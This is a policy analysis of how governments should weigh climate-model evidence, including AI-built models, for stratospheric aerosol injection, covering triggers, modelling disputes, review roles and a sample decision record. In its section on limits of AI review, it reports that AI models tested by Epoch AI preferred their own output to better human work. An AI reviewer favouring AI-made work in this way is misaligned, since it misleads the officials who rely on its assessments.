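*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes how to write a plan that changes as evidence arrives, using water management in the Rhine delta as an example. Planners choose signposts, which are measurements that show whether the plan is still working. For each signpost they set a trigger, a value at which an agreed action begins. They also prepare alternatives in advance, in case the policy fails.

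The table applies this to SAI. The particle size comes from Reflective and the stratospheric limit from Stardust's proposal. The other values are illustrative.

| Signpost | Trigger | Agreed action |
|---|---|---|
| Typical particle radius | Above 0.5 micrometres | Stop increasing injection and recalculate the cooling per tonne |
| Sulphur needed to hold the temperature | 1.5 times the forecast for two years | Stop increasing injection and look for the cause, even if the temperature is on target |
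| Temperature of the tropical lower stratosphere | 1.5°C above normal | Reduce injection |
| Volcanic eruption | A large addition of sulphur to the stratosphere | Cut injection within weeks, and rebalance it if one hemisphere has cooled more |
| Regional rainfall | Outside the range that the models predicted | Begin an independent study of the cause |

The rainfall trigger starts a study instead of an automatic cut because false alarms are certain. If scientists monitor 100 regional quantities and test each at the usual 5 per cent level, about five will look abnormal even if SAI has no effect on them. An operator who reacted to every alarm would keep changing the programme, which would make its real effects harder to detect. But the plan should set a date by which scientists must report the study's results, or the programme could continue to grow while they wait for certainty.

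The official also needs to limit the programme's growth. If a programme adds 0.05°C of cooling a year and a regional harm takes 20 years to detect, the programme will be masking 1°C of warming by the time the harm is clear. Slower growth reduces the exposure but also makes the programme's effects harder to detect. The official could instead raise the cooling to 0.2°C, hold it there until a scheduled review, and increase it further only if someone makes a positive case for doing so. The drawback is that greenhouse warming continues in the meantime.

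Before the programme grows, the operator should test reducing injection, for example by halving it for a year and checking whether the particle layer thins as fast as predicted. This would test the equipment and the models of particle loss, though not the climate's response. Even a gradual end adds to warming. Removing 0.5°C of cooling over ten years adds about 0.5°C to the warming that greenhouse gases cause in that decade. The plan should therefore state which findings would justify stopping at once, despite the rapid warming that would follow. Rapid ozone loss might be one, but a slow drift in rainfall would usually call for a gradual reduction.

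## The dispute over models as evidence for solar geoengineering

Even a small first step, with triggers and a plan for stopping, requires a government to accept what models predict about it. Researchers who know the same simulations of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) disagree about whether a government should accept those predictions. Most accept that the particles would cool the planet, but they argue about the regional effects, whether the simulated programmes resemble any that governments would really run, and whether the research should continue at all.

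### From Crutzen's essay to 2026

Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone chemistry, brought solar geoengineering into mainstream science with an essay in 2006. He relied mainly on the cooling after the Pinatubo eruption and on rough calculations, and he wanted scientists to study the idea because governments were failing to cut emissions. Climate models played a small part at that stage. The first model study of the regional pattern of the response appeared in 2000, according to Irvine, Emanuel and colleagues (2019) in *Halving warming with idealized solar geoengineering moderates key climate hazards*. By 2019, at least 100 papers had examined how the climate would respond.

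Some early results were alarming. In 2008, a team led by the climate scientist Alan Robock simulated tropical and Arctic injections and found weaker summer monsoons in Africa and Asia. Later simulations gave less extreme results. In a critical review of this modelling, *Whose climate and whose ethics?*, McLaren (2018) says that the early studies arguably exaggerated such effects and that much recent work plays them down.

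The amount of cooling that researchers chose to simulate also affected the results. A widely cited 2013 model comparison found that SAI would weaken monsoon rainfall, but it assumed a programme that offset all the warming. *Halving warming with stratospheric aerosol geoengineering moderates policy-relevant climate hazards* (Irvine and Keith, 2020) scales the same results to a programme that offsets half the warming. In the scaled results, the programme cancels most of the extra monsoon rain that carbon dioxide would bring, without reducing rainfall below its original level.

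By November 2026, the areas of agreement were fairly clear. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection of articles on the geopolitics of climate intervention, reports that volcanic eruptions and a wide variety of models indicate that stratospheric aerosol injection could start to cool the planet within months. Models disagree about whether rainfall would rise or fall in some regions.

### The halving-warming study

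Irvine and colleagues asked how much of the world's land would be worse off if solar geoengineering offset only half the warming. They used HiFLOR, a physics-based model with a grid fine enough (about 25 kilometres) to simulate strong hurricanes. Doubling carbon dioxide warmed the simulated climate by 2.0°C. In a second run, they also reduced the sun's output by 1 per cent, which left 0.93°C of warming. They compared 100-year averages from the two runs with those from a reference run under 1990 conditions.

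For every point on land outside Greenland and Antarctica, they tested whether dimming the sun moved the climate significantly closer to the reference or further from it, which they called "exacerbated". They applied the test to average temperature, the hottest temperature of the year, the wettest five days of the year, and water availability (rainfall minus evaporation).

Dimming reduced the temperature changes everywhere. It increased the change in water availability on 0.4 per cent of the land and the change in extreme rainfall on another 0.4 per cent. No large region was worse off on average by any of the four measures. Doubling carbon dioxide made hurricanes and other tropical cyclones 17.6 per cent more destructive, but adding dimming reduced that increase to 2.4 per cent. A separate method of simulating storms gave a 5.1 per cent increase without dimming and a 2.0 per cent decrease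 with it, so the size of the benefit is less certain than its direction.

Irvine and colleagues also estimated the effect of half dimming in 12 GeoMIP models by averaging each model's runs with no dimming and with full dimming. Depending on the model, half dimming worsened the change in water availability on 0.3 to 4.8 per cent of land. In western South America and South Africa, more models showed dimming worsening the change than lessening it.

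The obvious criticism of the study by Irvine and colleagues is that it simulated a dimmer sun rather than sulphate particles, which would also heat the lower stratosphere, affect ozone and scatter light. They chose dimming because models represent particles very differently, and a simpler change makes the models easier to compare. They warned that it would be premature to conclude that no region would face greater risks in a real deployment. But in publicity for the study, Irvine described a large reduction in risk "without significantly greater risks to any region", as Electrek (2019) reported, so an official who read only the news would have missed the warning.

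### The same test with simulated particles

Irvine and Keith repeated the test with high-emissions simulations that included sulphate particles, the stratospheric heating they cause, and a controller with three temperature targets. The table gives the results for water availability. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Case | Closer to the reference climate | Further from it | No significant difference |
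|---|---|---|---|
| Dimming offsets half the warming (HiFLOR) | 26.4% | 0.4% | 73.2% |
| Particles offset half the warming | 30.2% | 1.3% | 68.5% |
| Particles offset all the warming | 36.3% | 9.1% | 54.6% |
| Climate restored perfectly | 46.4% | 0.7% | 52.9% |

For the last row, the researchers used a second set of runs of the reference climate to represent geoengineering that fully restored that climate. Natural variability alone made 0.7 per cent of the land look worse off, so about half of the 1.3 per cent in the second row may be due to chance. Even full restoration produced a significant improvement on less than half the land. So a small share of land getting worse doesn't mean that the rest gets better, and a large share with no significant difference doesn't mean that geoengineering failed.

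Average water availability moved closer to the reference in 15 of 26 large regions and further from it in four. All four became wetter, which counts against the common belief that SAI would generally cause drought.

This retest answers the objection about dimming fairly well, but it used only one climate model. The researchers again estimated the effects of the half-strength programme by taking the halfway point between two sets of runs instead of simulating it, and they acknowledge that some changes in air circulation don't scale this way. The finding that a moderate programme does less regional harm than a full one is better supported than the figure of 1.3 per cent.

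### Grounds for confidence

Supporters of careful reliance on models don't claim that the models justify deployment. Kravitz and MacMartin (2020), in *Uncertainty and the basis for confidence in solar geoengineering research*, say that confidence in the projections is limited. They use a risk register, a list of ways a project could go wrong, to decide which uncertainties researchers should tackle first, such as the effects of heating the stratosphere and the mixing of air on scales too small for a model's grid. They recommend small, properly governed field experiments and targeted comparisons between models.

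They also argue that the design of a programme limits which uncertainties matter. For example, uncertainty about how 4°C of cooling would affect rainfall is irrelevant to a programme that will never exceed 0.5°C. This argument holds only if governments keep to the design.

Another reason for confidence is that some errors partly cancel. *On solar geoengineering and climate uncertainty* (MacMartin, Kravitz and Rasch, 2015) found that models' results for regional temperature and rainfall differed less when the simulations combined extra carbon dioxide with a dimmer sun than when they included only the extra carbon dioxide. Suppose one model warms by 2°C when carbon dioxide doubles and another by 4°C, because its climate is twice as sensitive to any change in heat. If dimming offsets half the extra heat, the models warm by 1°C and 2°C, and the gap between them halves.

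This cancellation works for errors that affect warming and cooling alike. An error in how particles grow or fall affects only the cooling, so nothing cancels it. The result also comes from simulations that dim the sun instead of adding particles.

### Competent operators and lasting cooperation

In most simulations, the geoengineering programme starts on time, follows one plan and runs for decades without interruption. McLaren cites the geographer Thilo Wiertz, who observed that such studies assume a single rational decision-maker. An election, a war or a budget dispute could change a real programme every few years. Even official reviews adopt the favourable case. The University of Exeter notes that the Royal Society's 2025 briefing considers a long-lasting, scientifically informed global programme across both hemispheres.

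Defenders can reply that this is a fault in the choice of scenarios, which modellers can correct. Modellers have already simulated sudden stops and programmes concentrated in one hemisphere. McLaren cites a 2013 study in which particles concentrated in the northern hemisphere led to drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, while particles concentrated in the southern hemisphere made it greener. In another study, southern injection made Atlantic hurricanes more frequent than a global programme did, and northern injection made them less frequent. These results are useful warnings about what a country acting alone could do to others.

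How likely such behaviour is remains a political judgement. Yahav and colleagues at Stardust think one powerful state could act alone but probably couldn't sustain a programme for decades. Research reported in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) also finds rogue players unlikely to gain control of the climate. By contrast, the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) calls existing analysis "scientifically sophisticated but politically simplistic". In its four scenarios for 2036, developed with more than 250 people, rivalry, the cost of living or self-defence may influence the decision more than climate science does.

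An official can deal with part of this disagreement by asking the developers to simulate bad management as well as good. The runs could include a five-year gap, a second operator who injects at a different latitude, and a programme twice as large as planned. The results can indicate which of these would do the most harm, though not how likely each one is.

### Averages, baselines and targets

McLaren's main argument is that modellers make value judgements when they choose what to measure, often without noticing. In one study he reviews, researchers simulated solar geoengineering with 12 models, divided the world into 22 regions, and asked how far the cooling could go before any region became worse off. When they gave temperature and rainfall equal weight, they concluded that no region need become worse off. When they counted only rainfall in the same simulations, any cooling made at least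 one region worse off in 11 of the 12 models.

Averages can hide a similar conflict. In a 2012 study that McLaren discusses, western Africa did best with 78 per cent of the full amount of cooling, which offset only 56 per cent of the global damage from warming. More cooling would have reduced global damage further, but at the expense of some of the world's poorest countries. The study's abstract nevertheless concluded that inequalities might be less severe than people often assume.

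Irvine and Keith's work is a partial reply, because halving the warming would stop well short of 78 per cent. But the reliability of a promise to stop there depends on the institution that makes it.

How well SAI performs also depends on what it is compared with. McLaren found that most studies compared it with unchecked emissions, often with carbon dioxide at four times its pre-industrial level. Suppose a region gets 800 millimetres of rain a year now, and would get 900 with unchecked emissions, 840 if SAI were added to those emissions, and 820 with rapid emission cuts and no SAI. SAI reduces the change in rainfall from 100 millimetres to 40 compared with unchecked emissions, but doubles it from 20 to 40 compared with rapid cuts. Newer GeoMIP experiments assume moderate emissions, which removes some of this bias, but the official should still ask for a comparison with faster cuts.

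A smaller change is also not always a benefit. Irvine and Keith accept that a dry region might welcome extra rain from climate change and could reasonably regard losing that rain as harm. The same change can also hurt some people more than others. A late monsoon that inconveniences a salaried worker may be a disaster for a family that eats what it grows.

More detailed data help reveal such differences. *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection* (Zarakas, Chay and colleagues, 2026) provides SAI simulations from two climate models, converted to a finer grid with two statistical methods, so that researchers anywhere can study local crops, water and heat. The methods are fitted to past observations of how local weather relates to the large-scale climate, and they rely on that relation continuing to hold. If SAI changed it, the finer maps would look more precise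 without being more accurate.

Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2016), in *Geoengineering as a design problem*, reply to the criticism about targets by reversing the usual order of work, choosing climate objectives first and then designing a strategy to meet them. They show that, in models, such a strategy can meet certain objectives together despite uncertainty. Stating the objectives first makes the value judgement visible, so other people can dispute it, but it doesn't settle whose objectives count.

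### Effects that nobody can know in advance

Some critics think better scenarios and fairer measures would not solve the main problem, which is that nobody can fully know the consequences in advance. Robock has long cited unexpected consequences as a reason to oppose deployment. The geographer Mike Hulme argued in a 2014 book that SAI is undesirable, ungovernable and unreliable, partly because no model can predict what it would do to local weather. Zarakas and colleagues, who produce data for SAI research, also accept that the consequences cannot be fully known beforehand.

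Defenders answer that continued warming will also bring surprises. In September 2026, the United Nations said the world would miss its target of limiting warming to 1.5°C (Al-Monitor, *UN says world must navigate 'reality' of 1.5C overshoot*, 2026). There are "no good outcomes" if temperatures stay above that level, according to the UN report (Berwyn, *Climate 'Overshoot' Is Coming*, 2026). Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management* cites a UN forecast that warming could peak at 2.2 to 3.6°C this century.

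These forecasts weaken any argument that assumes refusing SAI is safe. They don't show that SAI is safe, and they come partly from the same family of models used to study it. A person who trusts climate models to predict the harm from warming but rejects everything they predict about SAI needs to explain the difference. One good reason is that nobody has observed a sustained injection, which justifies trusting the models less about SAI, particularly about regional rainfall, but not ignoring them.

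### Whether research creates pressure to deploy

Other opponents object to the research itself. They fear that it will create a group of scientists, funders and companies with an interest in deployment, and that governments will use the prospect of cheap cooling as an excuse to delay emission cuts. In 2022, academics launched the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a campaign urging governments to rule out deployment, outdoor experiments, patents and public funding for developing the technology. Hundreds of researchers have signed it. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* cites researchers who argued in November 2026 that international law also supports non-use.

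SRM360's *Facts and Myths* points out that even after SAI had been used, nobody could tell how far it had delayed emission cuts, because there would be no world without it for comparison. For the same reason, supporters cannot show that the delay would be small.

Supporters reply that ignorance is also risky, because a government in a crisis might deploy SAI without knowing what it would do. MacMartin, Kravitz and colleagues (2016), in *Geoengineering with stratospheric aerosols*, add that researchers should be able to conclude that the idea is ineffective or inadvisable. This is a good test of a research programme, and an official can apply it by asking what result would make the funders stop.

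SCoPEx, a Harvard project, became the focus of this argument. The researchers planned to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how it mixed and reacted. In 2021, they cancelled a flight in Sweden that would have tested only the equipment. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, had objected to it. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without releasing any particles.

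Two kilograms could not have affected the climate, and the opponents were mostly concerned about what might follow. The cancellation was also a scientific loss, because small-scale mixing is one of the uncertainties that Kravitz and MacMartin wanted researchers to tackle first. carbondioxide-removal.eu's *FAQ on idealized solar geoengineering moderates key climate hazards* (2019) quotes a blog post in which one of the researchers on the halving-warming study called the study more important than progress on the group's stratospheric experiment. But a model can't supply the measurements the experiment was meant to provide.

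SCoPEx is evidence that opponents can stop a project, which counts against the idea that research leads inevitably to deployment. But the field has kept growing. In 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed about £57 million to Exploring Climate Cooling, a programme that includes modelling and a few small outdoor experiments. ARIA reasoned that models and laboratory work need physical data from outdoors. The Natural Environment Research Council, another British public funder, also announced money for research that year. In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on climate intervention. They remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

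### How official assessments judged the models

Official reviews have generally accepted the models' evidence that SAI would cool the planet, but not as a sufficient basis for using it.

- **United States, 2021.** The National Academies recommended a research programme of $100–200 million over five years, with ways to end it if the results were discouraging. They would allow outdoor releases only for important observations that models, laboratories and natural events could not provide.
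- **United Nations, 2023.** An expert panel convened by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) found that SAI was the only known option that could cool the planet within years. It judged large-scale deployment unwarranted and unwise for the time being. A separate issues note by UNEP calls the technology speculative, with "huge uncertainty".
- **European Union, 2024.** The European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on deployment.
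- **United Kingdom, 2025.** The Royal Society concluded that SAI could help to cool the planet but that its regional effects were uncertain and might make some climate impacts worse. It said that governments would also have to resolve serious questions of governance, cost and ethics before any decision.

These reviews drew on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate investigations would be. An official can still use them as a standard for judging new claims. A developer who says an AI-built model can predict rainfall under SAI country by country is going further than any of these reviews accepted, and should have to explain what new evidence supports the claim.

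### Companies

Private companies have made the dispute more urgent. Stardust, which is developing manufactured particles, has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Its researchers call deployment premature. In their paper on coordination between states, Yahav and colleagues propose that governments agree on how much sunlight the particles should reflect, because instruments can measure the particle layer. They acknowledge that estimating the effect on climate depends more on models, and that estimating the resulting damage depends on them even more.

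Drawing the line there is sensible, but it also suits Stardust. Measurements of the layer could show that the company had delivered what it promised, while a country that blamed the programme for a drought would have to rely on disputed models. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026), which Kushnir wrote with two Stardust colleagues and a law professor, argues that manufactured particles can help build the measurement tools any decision would need.

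Make Sunsets, a much smaller company, sells "cooling credits" to the public. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the company had enough cash for 13 months. Such credits depend on a modelled figure for the cooling per gram of sulphur dioxide. Buyers can't check that figure because the effect is far too small to measure.

### Lessons for other AI-built models

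Much of this dispute concerned choices that modellers made before and after running the model. The same choices arise when an AI-built model recommends a vaccination plan or a flood barrier. An official can ask who the model assumes will carry out the plan, what it compares the plan with, and whose losses an average hides. The official can also ask for the results with a different baseline or weighting, which takes little effort and can change the recommendation, as it did when researchers counted only rainfall.

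This scrutiny will be harder than the history of SAI research may suggest. Critics had two decades, published results from many models, and climate scientists who had worked with those models for years and knew how they tended to behave. When people doubted the dimming experiment, Irvine and Keith could test it within a year because another team had already simulated the particles and released the data. An official with a new AI-built model may have a few weeks, one developer, and hundreds of thousands of lines of code that few people have read.

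AI also makes models quick to build. In the El Niño exercise, agents built theirs in six hours. A developer could generate a hundred models and present the five that favour a project, and an opponent could do the same to argue against it. In climate science, the time and money needed to build a model have limited this kind of selection. A count of supporting models means little unless the official also knows how many the developer built and discarded. Faster model-building helps critics too. A university or a small country could build a rival model without a national climate centre, if it has the data and someone able to judge the result.

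Distrust of SAI models should not automatically extend to every AI-built model. Researchers have argued about SAI for so long partly because they can't try it on a small scale and observe the climate's response. A hospital, by contrast, can run an AI-built staffing model alongside its old method for a winter and drop the model if it does worse.

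## Who reviews the model and who decides

The checks described so far protect people only if someone has a duty to make them and the power to act on a bad result. Ministers have the authority to decide but can't inspect the code, and the developers, who know the model best, want the government to use it. A government should therefore divide the work and have each person sign for a part they can judge.

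### Duties, signatures and vetoes

The Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), which guides analysts across the British government, defines four roles. A commissioner requests the analysis, an analyst carries it out, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checks were adequate. A committee can fill a role, but one individual remains accountable for it. On a small job, one person may hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people.

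The table adapts these roles to a large intervention and adds the affected public, which has no formal role in the AQuA Book. The vetoes are suggestions.

| Role | Signs | May veto |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | The written answers about how the AI system made the model, and a list of the conditions tested | Use of the model outside those conditions |
| Independent reviewer | A report of the tests, the faults found and the parts nobody checked | Reliance on any output that depends on a failed or missing test |
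| Scientific adviser | A briefing that names the rival structures and what the error bars omit | Any official summary that drops them |
| Decision-maker | The decision, its limits and the reasons | The intervention, even if the model passes every test |
| Representatives of the affected public | The outcomes that count and the limits of acceptable harm | Changes to either after the results are known |

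The reviewer can veto the use of a model's prediction as evidence, but not the policy it supports. A minister could still approve the intervention on other grounds, but would have to state in writing that the rejected prediction played no part. If the veto also blocked the policy, reviewers might feel pressure to pass a model because they like the policy, or to fail it because they don't.

The public's veto is the hardest to design because stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would affect every country. Giving each country a veto would let any one government block SAI, but without vetoes a few powerful states could decide for everyone else. The narrower power in the table at least prevents officials from redefining acceptable harm once they know who would suffer it. Who may authorise SAI remains a matter for treaties and parliaments.

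### Four existing sets of rules

Several institutions already have rules for acting on models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. NASA-STD-7009B (2024) sets NASA's requirements for models and simulations. The AQuA Book is the British equivalent for government analysis. For medicines, the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a way to judge whether an AI model is credible enough for a particular use.

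| Rules | What raises the level of scrutiny | Closest approach to structural error |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | How much depends on the output, and how important its purpose is | Experts examine the model's design and assumptions, and consider assumptions that several models share |
| NASA | The model's influence on the decision, and the consequences of a mistake | Users must attach a warning to results from outside the validated conditions |
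| Government Analysis Function | The effect and likelihood of an error, and the complexity and novelty of the analysis | Analysts test whether the conceptual model is valid |
| FDA | The model's influence compared with other evidence, and the harm a wrong decision could do | Developers explain why they chose the modelling approach |

All four provisions increase scrutiny as the stakes rise, but none requires a developer to build an alternative model with a different structure and check whether the decision still holds under it. A reviewer of SAI would have to add that requirement.

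NASA's standard comes closest to dealing with structural error. It distinguishes uncertainty that comes from a model's assumptions and formulas from uncertainty about its parameters. A warning must state which limit the user exceeded, by how much and with what likely consequences. Under this rule, nearly every prediction about decades of injection would carry a warning. NASA also recommends, but does not require, a record of significant physical processes that the uncertainty analysis left out. Projects choose their own pass thresholds and report whether the model met them. A NASA handbook (2026) gives guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

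The FDA illustrates its method with two hypothetical cases. In one, an AI model alone decides which patients in a drug trial can go home after a dose that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. The model's influence and the possible harm are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, an AI system checks the amount of liquid in vials of a drug. An error could be serious, but staff also measure a sample from every batch, so the model has less influence and the risk is medium. Small field experiments could similarly reduce a model's influence by providing other evidence about how SAI particles form. They could not do this for monsoon rainfall, where the model would remain almost the only evidence.

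Two of the four have clear limits as precedents. The Federal Reserve's guidance is not enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, though it would presumably still cover a conventional model written by an AI agent. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from one of the other regulators, says the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The FDA issued its guidance as a draft for comment, "not for implementation". *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the departure of the agency's commissioner and its chief AI officer has made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

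The AQuA Book observes that analysts can rarely reduce the effect of an error, so they reduce its likelihood with more checks. A decision-maker can reduce the effect by approving a smaller intervention. This option matters for structural error because extra checking does little to reveal a process that nobody has thought of.

### Pandemic forecasts on their way to ministers

Rules about signatures matter because a model's uncertainty is easily lost before its results reach a minister, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. In March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody took precautions. In the same period, the White House used forecasts from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle, which fitted curves to reported deaths. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy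 interface* (Thorén and Gerlee, 2024) reports that both models greatly overestimated important outcomes, such as daily deaths.

Thorén and Gerlee describe how modellers "domesticate" uncertainty, or make it manageable by representing some of it and ignoring the rest. A modeller might allow for uncertainty about how many people each patient infects, but leave out what happens to hospitals that run near capacity for months. The modeller may do this for reasons unrelated to how much the omission matters to a minister, such as lacking the expertise to include it, fearing that it would make the model unstable, or having no place for it in the software.

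A model's error bar covers the uncertainty that remains once its assumptions are set. Thorén and Gerlee point to the COVID-19 forecasts that the CDC collected. The models used the same data, but some gave much wider ranges than others because their assumptions differed. A minister who saw only one forecast could not have known how much the ranges varied.

In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) checked the first IHME model's forecasts of deaths in individual US states. The next day's deaths fell outside the 95 per cent range as much as 70 per cent of the time, when they should have done so about 5 per cent of the time. Later versions had wider ranges that captured more of the outcomes, but the researchers doubted that ranges so wide were useful for policy.

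The Imperial figure had a different weakness. *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) found that the results of the model behind it were most sensitive to 19 of its 940 parameters, and that uncertainty in these inputs could grow by up to 300 per cent in the output. The analysis covered only the parameters, not the model's structure.

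New variants of the virus show why a model's structure mattered too. Scientists raised the possibility of new variants early in the pandemic, and in November 2020 the alpha variant emerged in England and spread about 30 per cent more easily. Suppose each infected person infects 0.9 others under existing restrictions. After ten rounds of infection, new cases fall to about a third of their starting level. With a variant that spreads 30 per cent more easily, each person infects 1.17 others, and new cases rise almost fivefold. A model that assumes the virus won't change cannot include this rise in its range of forecasts, however precisely its builders estimate the 0.9.

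Some critics objected less to the wrong predictions than to how modellers and officials presented the uncertainty. Defenders of the Imperial model reply that 510,000 was an estimate of deaths without precautions, not a forecast. People did take precautions, so the lower death toll doesn't refute it. This defends the Imperial figure well, but it doesn't excuse next-day forecasts whose ranges so often missed the actual outcome. Thorén and Gerlee also accept that modellers have to leave things out, and a government could not have waited for a complete model in March 2020. But passing on the number without the list of omissions is an avoidable fault, and the adviser's veto is meant to prevent it.

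### Limits of human review

Human reviewers may also think they understand a model better than they do. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett describe three such illusions in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). Scientists who rely on AI may overestimate how deeply they understand a subject. They may believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis, not just those that suit the AI tools. They may also regard the tools as neutral, although the tools reflect their data and their makers' choices. An official could have all three illusions after reading a fluent AI-written explanation of a climate model.

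Messeri and Crockett offer an argument rather than an experiment, but medical studies have measured how people defer to automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the last 40 scans. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Experience helped a great deal, but the most experienced radiologists still fell from 82 per cent correct when the suggestion was right to 46 per cent when it was wrong.

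Reliance on AI may also erode that expertise. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall. If AI agents write most climate models, fewer young scientists will learn to build one, and a government may later struggle to find people who can tell when a model is wrong. Governments should therefore pay some scientists to keep building models themselves.

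An institution can measure how well its reviewers find errors. Britain's energy department trains staff with a model that colleagues have sabotaged, according to the AQuA Book. A government could also plant errors during a real review. Suppose it plants 20 in a copy of the model, and the reviewers find 12 of them, or 60 per cent. They also find nine genuine errors. If the genuine errors were equally hard to find, there were probably about 15, so about six remain undiscovered. Some of the planted errors should be processes left out of the model, since these are harder to notice than faulty lines of code.

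The reviewers should also write down what they expect before they see the AI system's answer. This won't stop them from deferring to the system, but it leaves a record of any disagreement they dropped after seeing its answer.

### Limits of AI review

AI reviewers have a clear advantage when there is more code than people can read, and they find real errors. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as errors in formulas and calculations. Human experts examined 316 suspected mistakes and confirmed 263, though most were minor. An AI reviewer also caught subtle faults in the code of legoESM.

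The errors an AI reviewer finds are mostly ones that a reader can confirm from the text. If the scientific model omits a process, nothing in the code shows the omission, and an AI reviewer that learned from the same scientific literature as the builder may not know about the process either. Using another company's AI as the reviewer helps only partly, because different companies' AI models often make similar errors.

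AI reviewers may also favour AI work. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. An AI reviewer with this bias could approve an AI-built climate model and reject a sounder one written by people. Results on Epoch's tasks don't show how large this bias would be in a review of a climate model.

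If an AI reviewer reports an error in a model and a person or a test confirms it, the error counts no matter who found it. But its finding no errors is weak evidence that there are none. AI systems should therefore search for faults as widely as possible but should not sign the reviewer's report.

### Value judgements inside the model

A reviewer can find every coding error and still miss choices that favour some people over others. Winsberg and Harvard use the term "representational decisions" for choices about what to include in a model and how to include it. They compare models to underground railway maps, which distort distances because passengers mainly need to know where to change trains. The same map would mislead someone who wanted to walk. Similarly, a climate model that reports only annual rainfall may give a reservoir manager enough information but leave a farmer unaware that the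 monsoon will be late.

Philosophers disagree about how scientists should handle such judgements. Thorén and Gerlee describe two responses, in which scientists either accept that values enter their work and manage them responsibly, or state uncertainties clearly enough for others to make the judgements. Clear reporting works well for a final result, such as a probability of drought. It works less well for the many choices made while building a model, because readers never see most of the alternatives.

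Winsberg and Harvard conclude that modellers need strategies for managing value judgements, possibly including public participation. The affected public has the strongest claim to choose which outcomes count and how much harm is acceptable, while scientists should choose the equations. Some decisions need both groups, such as how strict to make a test for drought. A stricter test produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harm, so the people who would bear that harm should help decide how strict it is.

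Participation takes time, and whoever organises it can influence the result by choosing whom to invite. Participation is most useful before the developers choose the model's outputs and the optimiser's objective. If people raise a new concern later, such as the date of the first rains, the developers should add it to the model and run the model again.

An AI agent building a model can make hundreds of decisions about how to represent the system in a few hours, without anyone noticing. The AQuA Book recommends logging each assumption with who made it, why, how much it matters and who approved it. A named person should review and take responsibility for each assumption an agent made. If the log is too long to review in full, the reviewer should start with the assumptions that change the recommendation.

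### A one-page decision record

NASA requires that reports to decision-makers include warnings, the uncertainty in the results and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. A one-page decision record can include all of this, along with the limits of the approval and the name of the person who can stop the intervention.

The person with the authority to stop the programme should not work for the operator, which may earn money for every tonne it injects, or for the minister who approved the programme and may be reluctant to admit a mistake. That person also needs their own budget and direct access to the measurements. Restarting should be harder than stopping, and the approval should expire unless someone makes a new case for it.

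The record below is an invented example of the format, not an argument for approval. In it, a developer has asked to cool the planet by 1°C, and the government has decided to allow a much smaller first stage.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | Approve up to 0.2°C of cooling for ten years. Refuse the request for 1°C. |
| **Evidence accepted** | Volcanic eruptions and models not used to design the plan support global cooling of 0.07 to 0.17°C per million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. |
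| **Evidence rejected** | The AI-built model's rainfall forecasts for individual countries. The reviewer vetoed them because the model failed the test with high carbon dioxide and a cool ocean. |
| **Unresolved rival structures** | Particles may grow beyond 0.5 micrometres, which would roughly halve the cooling per tonne. Models also disagree about how tropical rainfall would respond. |
| **Allowance for unknown errors** | The panel assumed a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw in the case for injection, and the same for the case for refusal. |
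| **Limits** | No more than 3 million tonnes a year, even if cooling falls short of 0.2°C. Any increase needs a new decision record. |
| **Triggers** | The agreed values for particle size, sulphur use, stratospheric temperature, volcanic eruptions and regional rainfall. The monitoring agency publishes the measurements every month. |
| **What this stage may not reveal** | Changes in average South Asian rainfall, which could take much longer than ten years to detect. |
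| **Authority to stop** | The director of the monitoring agency, or a deputy, both named here. Either can order an immediate stop or a gradual reduction without the minister's consent. Restarting requires the minister's and the reviewer's signatures. |
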